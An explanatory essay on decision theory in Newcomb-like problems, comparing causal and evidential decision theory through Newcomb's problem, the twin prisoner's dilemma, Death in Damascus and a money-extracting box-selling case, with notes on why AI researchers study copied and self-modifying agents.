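# Making decisions when the world contains copies or reliable predictions of the decision-maker

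## What changes when the world contains a copy or a prediction of the chooser

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts when it is uncertain what each will lead to. In most of the decisions it covers, the facts that determine the outcome of each act are unrelated to how the agent thinks. How a coin lands, for example, has nothing to do with how someone decided to bet on it. In a Newcomb-like problem, the agent's choice is evidence about something that matters to the agent but that the choice does not cause. Often this is because the world contains a copy of the agent (another system that runs the same decision procedure on the same relevant input) or a predictor (anything that reliably forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast). Philosophers have disagreed about such problems since 1969. Artificial intelligence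 researchers also took them up in the 2010s, because programs, unlike people, can be copied and their code can be read.

### Expected utility and dominance

A decision problem consists of acts, states of the world, and outcomes, where an act and a state together determine an outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = $10. An agent who values every dollar equally should prefer the ticket to $9 in cash but accept $11 for it.

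Sometimes the agent doesn't need probabilities to choose. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every state. A second ticket that pays $25 on heads and $5 on tails dominates the first, so an agent who can have either one for free should take the second whether or not the coin is fair.

Dominance reasoning can also go badly wrong. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam and assigns these utilities:

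| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

In both columns the student does better by not studying, since not studying is more fun. But studying makes passing more likely. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing after studying and 20% confident without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

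To block the student's mistake, decision theorists require that the states in such a table be independent of the acts. "Independent" has at least two meanings here. A state is causally independent of an act if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. It is probabilistically independent of the act if learning of the act would leave the agent's confidence in the state unchanged. The distinction hardly matters for coin tosses or weather, which are independent of the agent's acts in both senses, or for the exam, because passing depends on studying in both senses. It does matter for copies and predictors, because the agent's choice has no influence on what they do or have done but is strong evidence of it.

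### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In 1969, Nozick published it in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast which the agent would do. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is reliable.

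| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists conditions that close loopholes in the story. Nobody can change the contents once the predictor has filled the boxes. The agent has plenty of time to think, but only after the boxes are filled, because earlier thoughts might have influenced the prediction. Each agent plays once and cares only about the money from that round, so reputation plays no part. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Nothing the agent knows about itself, such as a headache or a first leaning toward one box, gives it reason to think the predictor is more or less accurate in its own case.

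Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we weight each outcome by its probability given the act, as in the exam, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Dominance reasoning instead favors two-boxing, which pays $1,000 more in each column. Here, unlike in the exam, nothing the agent does can change which column it is in. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or holds a million dollars. The agent knows this in advance, so it seems it might as well take both.

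Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem objected that dominance reasoning requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the presence of the million is not independent in this way. They were right about that, but a two-boxer can reply that causal independence is the kind that matters. The two main theories disagree about which kind of independence matters. Causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends two-boxing, is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends one-boxing, is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on having performed it, so it treats the act as evidence about the world.

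Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. According to Neal, fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a stock example from game theory. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Both fare better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each fares better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the twin version the other player is a copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the following payoffs, of which only the agent's own appear here:

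| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting adds 1 in either column, so it dominates. But two identical deterministic programs given the same input make the same choice, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 never occur. The agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. EDT therefore recommends cooperating. CDT recommends defecting, because the agent has no contact with its copy and cannot change what the copy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes the causal side in a version with psychological twins. It calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that cooperating is a good sign that the other player will cooperate but does not cause them to.

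### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis held that the two problems differ only in their trappings, such as whether the other party is a forecaster or an equal. He retells the dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a clear box, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the partner leaves the thousand. A prisoner's own choice therefore has no effect on whether that prisoner receives the million.

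Newcomb's problem matches this description except in the last clause, where the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction either; it is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could justify one. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the situation, and seeing whether it takes the thousand. An imperfect replica can still be informative, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner.

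Let T be the value of the thousand, M the value of the million, and R the agent's confidence that it and the replica will decide alike, assumed to be the same whichever way the agent decides. Given that the agent leaves the thousand, its expected value is R × M. Given that it takes the thousand, its expected value is (1 − R) × M + T. Leaving the thousand therefore has the higher expected value when R exceeds (1 + T/M)/2. With a thousand against a million, R must exceed 0.5005, so the replica need only be slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

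The same formula applies to the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. Each payoff is the sum of 1 if the agent defects and 2 if the copy cooperates. The 1 corresponds to the thousand and the 2 to the million, so r is one half and the threshold is 75%. If the other player matches the agent 90% of the time, cooperating has an evidential expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. At 70%, cooperating has 1.4 and defecting has 1.6, so EDT, like CDT, recommends defecting.

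By Lewis's argument, someone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable has the same reason to cooperate with a reliable enough twin. The argument also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as a fantasy, since, as Lewis observes, prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". It doesn't settle which theory is right, though Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect, no matter how reliable the predictor or how similar the partner.

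Others deny that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that it is even two Newcomb problems side by side. Neal thinks the dilemma is closer to a simpler "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem, constructed to bring out causal intuitions, and holds that defecting in the dilemma is correct. The equivalence can be doubted for ordinary prisoners, who may have little reason to treat their own choice as evidence about a stranger's. Lewis allowed for this, noting that the two conceptions of rationality no longer clash when the evidence is too weak. When the partner is a copy, the description of the case specifies how strong the evidence is, so this particular doubt does not arise.

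### How the world can carry information about the chooser

The connection between two choosers' decisions is tightest when one is an exact copy of the other. Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double in the other half of a universe. To have a bird killed there, one need only throw a stone here, since the double cannot fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done. The connection is looser between near-copies. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that two AI systems may come from the same learning algorithm and similar training data. Each system's choice is then good but not conclusive evidence about the other's.

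A predictor can use a copy to forecast an agent's choice by running the agent's decision procedure in advance, then acting on the result. Lewis thought it didn't matter what the copy was made of, whether bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human being is possible only through such a simulation, and that the technology for it does not exist and may never exist. The simulation also raises the question of whether the agent might itself be the simulated one, and for that reason Neal thinks even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing in this case.

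A predictor can study a program's source code and work out what the program will do, perhaps without running it. The prediction may be certain or only probable, depending on how hard the code is to analyze. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

A predictor can work without access to the agent's mind if age, education or past behavior correlates with how people choose. Neal maintains that someone could build a real Newcomb problem this way today, with predictions accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, though practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will. A large election needs no predictor, because a voter may take their own decision to vote as evidence about what the many voters who think alike will do. Arbital's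 *Newcomblike decision problems* describes this as perhaps the most realistic case.

Even without a copy or a prediction, a common cause can make a choice evidence of an outcome that the choice does not cause. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If that had been true, smoking would have been evidence of cancer without causing it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. Under EDT, not smoking is then the better choice if smokers are more than ten percentage points more likely than non-smokers to get cancer.

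These mechanisms don't have to be nearly perfect for the theories to conflict. Whether they conflict depends on how far the choice shifts the probability of the good state, compared with what the agent gives up. Near-perfect accuracy matters for narrower claims, above all the claim that the unmatched outcomes in the tables cannot occur, which holds only for an exact copy or an infallible predictor. Some theorists consider one-boxing plainly rational in that limiting case, where the choice seems to be between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this because an agent who one-boxes would still have done better by taking both. Arif Ahmed argued in a 2015 paper, listed in PhilPapers' *Causal Decision Theory*, that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that the impression comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. If he is right,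 anyone who one-boxes against a perfect predictor but two-boxes against a 99% accurate one needs to explain why the last percentage point matters.

### What it means to say that the answer is unclear

The answer is unclear because the theories disagree. The two camps can accept the same payoffs and the same predictor accuracy, and agree that one-boxers usually leave with more money, but they dispute whether that is a reason to one-box. Further facts about the boxes would not settle this. Loose argument makes the disagreement worse. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Even people who agree on the act can differ about the reason for it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing but argue that the causal dominance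 principle, on which the standard argument for two-boxing rests, is false.

Even after someone has chosen a decision theory, the theory may be too incomplete to recommend an act. To compare acts, an agent needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if it chose a given act, including acts it will not choose. A deterministic program will perform exactly one act, so evaluating the others means describing a world in which the program does something it does not actually do. If the world also contains a copy of the program, the description must specify what the copy does there. The usual causal method changes the agent's act and leaves the copy's act as it was, which yields a combination that cannot occur. The two acts are logically dependent, meaning that they are linked because both follow from the same computation, although neither causes the other.

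Respecting that link is hard because there is no agreed account of where it holds. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask whether a program counts as an identical copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. A person can be entirely convinced that an agent should cooperate with its copy and still have no rule for these cases.

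CDT's advice can also depend on when the agent asks for it. Suppose a programmer is about to write a program that will play the twin dilemma against a copy of itself. The programmer's decision affects both players, so a cooperating program yields 2 and a defecting one yields 1, and CDT recommends writing one that cooperates. Now suppose the program has already been copied, and the programmer can still alter one of the two. The change won't affect the other program, so CDT recommends switching to defection for an extra 1. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are full. These positions are consistent because the agent can affect different things at the two times.

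### Why AI researchers took up the question

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to make very capable AI systems safe. They started from the premise that testing cannot show how such a system will behave in situations its designers never imagined, so designers should be able to state exactly what a good decision is. They regarded the twin dilemma as a simple case in which the standard causal account misstates what a good decision is. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute issued in 2015, listed as an open problem how to account for correlations between an AI system's behavior and that of its environment or of other agents. It also noted that most work on automated planning assumes CDT, which it called "not stable under reflection in general", and asked which theory would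 be stable.

People routinely copy software, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect that different people may use copies or near-copies of the same agent to act on their behalf, so that the agent ends up dealing with itself. They add that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows EDT, or one that learns to cooperate with its copy. Neal restricts Newcomb's problem to human participants, and doubts that near-perfect prediction is possible because human thought is hard to simulate. A deterministic program is much easier to predict, because anyone who has the code and the input can run it and see what it chooses.

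## How causal decision theory handles copies and predictors

Causal decision theory grew out of the debate over Newcomb's problem. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that an agent should ask how probable an outcome would be if the agent were to perform an act. This can differ from how probable the outcome is given the news that the agent performs the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978, and several other philosophers soon published their own versions. The formulas differ, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

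### The rule in two forms

Lewis published his version in 1981. It relies on dependency hypotheses, which are complete statements of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it divides its confidence among them. If the hypotheses are K₁, K₂ and so on, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = P(K₁) × u(K₁ and A) + P(K₂) × u(K₂ and A) + …

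Here P(K₁) is the agent's confidence in K₁, and u(K₁ and A) is the utility of doing A if K₁ is true. The probabilities are unconditional, so the agent uses the same ones for every act. An agent following EDT would instead use the probability of K₁ given A, which can differ between acts.

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses: the opaque box is full, or it is empty. An agent that is 1% confident the box is full values one-boxing at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If it is 99% confident, the values are $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any level of confidence, so the agent can choose without estimating how likely the box is to be full.

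The formula gives bad results if the K's are not dependency hypotheses. Someone might divide the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The same sum then yields EDT's figures, which favor one-boxing. These possibilities are not dependency hypotheses because the agent's act helps determine which one is true. If the predictor expected one-boxing, for example, the agent can make the prediction wrong by taking both boxes. Lewis therefore allowed only dependency hypotheses in the sum.

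The other form uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, one deletes every arrow leading into the act's node, sets the node to that act, and works out what changes further along the arrows. CDT recommends the act a with the highest E(U | do(a)), the expected utility when this intervention sets the act to a. EDT uses the ordinary conditional expectation, E(U | a).

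Suppose the agent's character influences both the prediction and the choice in Newcomb's problem. An observer who sees the choice learns something about the agent's character, and therefore about the prediction. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates a choice by intervening on it, which removes the arrow from character to choice in the causal graph. A choice set in this way is no evidence about the prediction, so the opaque box is as likely to be full as it was before. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds nodes to the graph for the mechanisms behind each variable, including the rule that produces the agent's choice. CDT intervenes on the choice but not on the rule, so a prediction based on the rule does not change.

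Pearl's method requires a graph in which the agent's act is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has said how to draw such a graph for a real machine, whose acts arise from many transistors and which may be spread over several computers. Using a single node can also leave out things that matter. For example, a graph without the transistors may not show that acts requiring more computation could overheat the machine.

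In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both forms give the same result. Let p be the agent's confidence that its copy will cooperate. Cooperating has an expected utility of p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p, and defecting has p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. An agent that knows its copy also follows CDT will expect the copy to defect, so its p will be near 0 and it will correctly expect to get 1. It can agree that two cooperators would get 2 each, but it believes it controls only one player, and cooperating alone would get it 0.

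### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Supporters of two-boxing usually argue that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reject the argument, describes an analogy that supporters use. If a lesion caused both smoking and lung cancer, giving up smoking would be irrational, because smoking cannot cause the lesion. One-boxing looks irrational in the same way, because taking the second box cannot remove money from the first. Supporters also cite formal results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

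The standard objection is known as "Why ain'cha rich?" If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a hundred one-boxers can expect a total of about $99 million, and a hundred two-boxers about $1.1 million. The two-boxers claim to have chosen better, but nearly all of them leave with $1,000.

Causal theorists accept the figures in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where most participants who take both boxes leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one get a million. They consider taking both boxes rational, and their usual explanation is that the predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers mostly face a full box and two-boxers mostly face an empty one, so their winnings reflect the luck of their situation as well as the quality of their choice. Among people who face the same contents, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more. The philosopher James Joyce says that two-boxers make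 the best of the situation they are in.

Some version of this reply must be sound. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that any decision theory does worse than a rival in a problem that pays people simply for using the rival. Newcomb's problem is less arbitrary, since the predictor pays for the act it expects and not for the theory behind it. The reply also fits the twin dilemma poorly, because nobody there hands out rewards. Two defectors get 1 each because each faces a defector. A causal theorist can still say that each did the best it could against a defector, but has to add that the defector was an exact copy of its own reasoning.

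Sjölander makes the dispute about wealth more precise by asking what would happen if a policymaker taught everyone in a population the same theory. If people taught CDT take two boxes and people taught EDT take one, teaching CDT gains each person $1,000 from the clear box. It also reduces their expected winnings by $1,000,000 times the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. People taught CDT therefore earn more on average only if that increase is less than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor uses only age, sex and schooling, the lesson changes no forecasts, and people earn more with CDT. If the predictor can read neural activity that the lesson has altered, they almost certainly earn more with EDT. One-boxers may be richer than two-boxers in both cases, but teaching people to one-box would make them richer only in the second.

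### Neal's predictors without simulation

In August 2026 Neal argued that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem because they don't picture how the predictor works. One feasible method sorts people into categories, such as those born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, and bases its predictions on the rate of one-boxing in each. Suppose 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. A predictor that always forecasts the majority choice correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. It can make these accuracy rates equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

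The predictor has to learn these rates from real behavior, since people may not do what they say they would. In Neal's method, the predictor falsely tells a sample of people that its forecasts already have a certain accuracy, fakes the evidence, and watches what they choose. If the rates it finds don't support that accuracy, it repeats the test on new people with a lower figure until the rates do support it. Later participants can then have a true belief about the predictor, based on real evidence.

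The setup works only if participants don't know certain things. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that most philosophy students take both boxes, can work out that her opaque box is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal shows mathematically that participants can know a lot and still treat the predictor's accuracy as applying to them, provided that nothing they know distinguishes their own category from the others. Real people know a lot about themselves, so no one can guarantee that this condition holds, but Neal's argument requires only that such a case be easy to imagine.

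To bring out causal intuitions, Neal adds an "impersonal" version in which everyone receives the same prediction. Say the participants are adults in Toronto. The predictor estimates what share of them would take one box. If it is a majority, the predictor puts the million in every participant's opaque box, and otherwise it puts nothing in any of them. Participants know that the share is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who finds the two equally likely, and considers themselves typical, should take their own choice as evidence. After one-boxing, their probability that the share is 80% is

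(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. CDT recommends two-boxing as usual. Neal observes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing fails here, because either everyone in Toronto gets the million or no one does, so two-boxers always end up with $1,000 more than one-boxers there.

Neal then applies the conclusion to the ordinary problem. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion, reading and much else. Any of these differences might influence both how they choose and how the predictor classifies them. If a participant knew which influences were real, taking both boxes would clearly be right, just as smoking is right for someone who knows whether they have the lesion. Neal concludes that since this holds for every possible set of influences, it also holds for someone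 who doesn't know which set is real. The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor who relies on a gene. A participant could pay $500 to learn which variant they have, but they would take both boxes whatever the result, so they may as well take both now and keep the $500.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this last step. Before the test, the agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so the agent faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in them. Ahmed thinks that assuming only causal knowledge matters would beg the question against EDT. He seems right about the logic. Neal moves from what the agent should do under each known set of influences to what they should do when the influences are unknown. This is dominance reasoning again, applied to the causes of the prediction instead of the contents of the box. The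 support for this step comes from how compelling the concrete cases are, and a committed evidentialist can resist them.

The impersonal version also does not fully answer the objection about wealth. Suppose there are many cities of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Within each city, the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. Across all the cities, however, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A participant who doesn't know which kind of city they live in can ask why they should compare people only within a city. Neal's best answer is that no individual can change which kind of city it is. Most people seem to find this convincing when a person's choice is statistically linked to those of thousands of strangers.

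Neal's argument is less convincing for copies. He imagines an agent that learns every detail of the link between its choice and the prediction and still has a choice to make. With a deterministic program and its copy, that link is the program itself, so an agent that fully worked out what the program does would already know what it will choose. Neal does not extend the argument to predictors that simulate the agent, and his case for two-boxing is strongest against forecasters who use crude statistics.

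### Rewriting itself before and after being copied

CDT recommends different choices over time to an agent that can change its own code, just as it recommends different choices to a programmer before and after a program is copied. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a twin dilemma in four steps.

| Time | Event | Advice of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Become a cooperator |
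| 2 | Someone copies the agent | No choice to make |
| 3 | Each copy may rewrite itself | Remain a defector |
| 4 | The copies play the dilemma | Defect, unless rewritten earlier |

At time 1, rewriting itself raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so it would give up something worth almost 1 for the chance to do so. If it misses that chance, each copy at time 3 still wants what the agent wanted at time 1, but it treats the other's code as outside its influence and does not rewrite itself, so both get 1.

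Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable system would repair only part of this defect by itself. An agent that follows CDT would rewrite itself to make, from then on, whatever choices its causal reasoning at the time of the rewrite would have selected. The new agent does well in any Newcomb-like problem that begins later, because the rewrite can influence the copies and predictions involved. It still two-boxes when the predictor examined the agent before the rewrite.

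A case called Retro Blackmail exploits this gap. An honest AI researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher could release a virus that will cause $150 million in damage to each of them unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay, and the researcher knows this.

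An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse payment is safe, because the researcher foresees the change and does not release the virus. A CDT agent does not rewrite itself, because it treats the probability r of an attack as fixed. The researcher's forecast depends on the agent's original code, which nothing the agent does now can change. The agent expects to lose 150r million dollars if it becomes a refuser and 100r million if it remains a payer, so remaining a payer looks better for any r above zero. The researcher predicts this reasoning, releases the virus and collects the money. If the agent were certain of an attack, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the protective change, because it calculates that the change would cost it $50 million.

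CDT's recommendation to pay in Retro Blackmail depends on the researcher's use of the agent's old code. If the researcher were going to inspect the agent again after the rewriting, refusing to pay would cause a different forecast, and CDT would recommend refusing. The programmers who write the original code can also influence the forecast, so CDT advises them to write an agent that refuses. Causal theorists can therefore treat Retro Blackmail as they treat Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether an act is rational given the agent's circumstances from whether an agent that had made no earlier mistakes would do it. Paying may be rational in the first sense even if bad design led to it. A designer would still have to anticipate the problem and build something other than a CDT agent.

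### Predictions used against the agent

CDT at least gives a steady answer in the problems so far, but it doesn't when a predictor tries to make the agent's choice turn out badly, whatever it is. Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example, Death in Damascus, based on an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the city he isn't in. Death has already decided where to go, using a very reliable prediction of where the man will be.

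Suppose the man is inclined to go to Aleppo. This is evidence that Death is waiting there, so by causal reasoning he would do better to stay in Damascus. But as he decides to stay, he gains evidence that Death is coming to Damascus, and Aleppo looks better again, so whichever city he settles on, his decision gives him a reason to choose the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes CDT as facing fatal counterexamples of this general kind.

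A choice is "ratifiable" if it still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent is certain of making it. Two-boxing is ratifiable because someone certain of taking both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty and still prefers $1,000 to nothing. Defecting against a copy is ratifiable for the same reason, but one-boxing and cooperating are not. In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, so a rule that permits only ratifiable choices leaves the man with no permitted choice.

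Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT can give the wrong answer even when one option seems clearly better than the other. In his Psychopath Button case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, he apparently should press it, because he currently thinks he would survive. Most people think he should not press it.

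In Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases, a woman considers shooting a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. She is initially 30% confident that she has the lesion, so shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with 12.5% of those who don't. If she becomes certain that she will shoot, the value of shooting falls to −5, and if she becomes certain that she won't, it rises to 7.5, so neither choice is ratifiable.

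Some causal theorists reply that Egan stops the deliberation too early. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had modeled deliberation as a process in which the agent becomes more inclined toward whichever act looks better at the moment, takes that inclination into account as evidence, and recalculates. In Murder Lesion the woman starts out 28% confident that she will shoot. Shooting looks good, so her confidence rises, and with it her confidence that she has the lesion. If the rates of 75% and 12.5% stay fixed, the process ends when she is 60% confident that she will shoot, because

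0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

If the chance that she has the lesion is 50%, shooting and not shooting both have a value of 0, so she has no reason to lean further toward either.

In Frank Arntzenius's version of CDT, a rational agent's confidence in its own acts should settle at an equilibrium like this one. Joyce argues that an agent should not act on its first estimate when thinking longer supplies free and relevant evidence. On his view, CDT does not require the woman to shoot, and once she reaches equilibrium she may rationally shoot or refrain. This answers the charge that CDT insists on shooting, but it doesn't fully capture the intuition behind Egan's cases that shooting is a mistake. The woman can still foresee that if she shoots, she will probably miss.

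Simon Huttegger has used a related model of deliberation to reconcile the advice of evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends this approach to unstable problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. For example, a deliberator in equilibrium may be evenly balanced between Damascus and Aleppo, while someone with access to the deliberator's code knows which city the deliberator will choose.

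The man could choose a city by tossing a coin. If Death can predict the man's decisions with 90% accuracy but cannot predict the coin, choosing a city outright gives him a 10% chance of survival and tossing gives him 50%. Yet CDT has difficulty recommending the toss. If the man thinks both cities are equally dangerous, he assigns each a 50% chance of survival, so the coin looks no better to him than going straight to either one. If he thinks one city is safer, going there looks better than tossing the coin.

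### An offer that loses money

Causal decision theorists win less in Newcomb's problem than they might have, but they don't lose money. A two-boxer who expects an empty box would never pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a CDT agent voluntarily hands over money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both the buyer and the seller believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no way to randomize that the seller can't predict.

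Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 holds $3 if she expected him to buy box 2 or nothing, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them is one half or more. The buyer therefore values at least one box at 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 or more. It costs $1, so under CDT he should buy it.

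The seller probably predicted which box he would buy and left that box empty. The box he buys has only a 0.25 probability of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. He pays $1 for it and loses an average of 25 cents, when he could have declined and lost nothing. He will agree with this calculation as soon as he has paid, because his purchase then counts as evidence about what is in the box.

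The seller doesn't have to predict very well. Suppose she is right 55% of the time about which box he takes, and reduces the prize to $2.10. If he thinks a box has an even chance of being full, it is worth $1.05 to him, so he buys it for $1. She pays out only 0.45 × $2.10 = 94.5 cents on average, and makes 5.5 cents. People are often this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

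A further offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes. He knows he will buy one if the sale goes ahead and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. This guarantees him a loss, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrationality.

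One reply is that a genuine CDT agent would be unpredictable, perhaps because it tosses a coin. But orthodox CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, so an agent can follow it perfectly while breaking ties by a rule the seller knows. If the agent is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choice exactly. Tossing a coin doesn't necessarily help either, because the seller might empty both boxes if she sees the agent do it. Tossing would then cause a loss, so CDT would recommend against it and the original problem would return.

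A causal theorist might instead defend the purchase. The seller expects the buyer to take at most one box, so at least one always contains $3, and a buyer who declines always passes up a $2 profit. Two-boxers make the same complaint about one-boxers, but it is weaker here because the one-boxer knows which act would have added $1,000, while the buyer doesn't know which box contains the money and has reason to think it is the one he won't choose.

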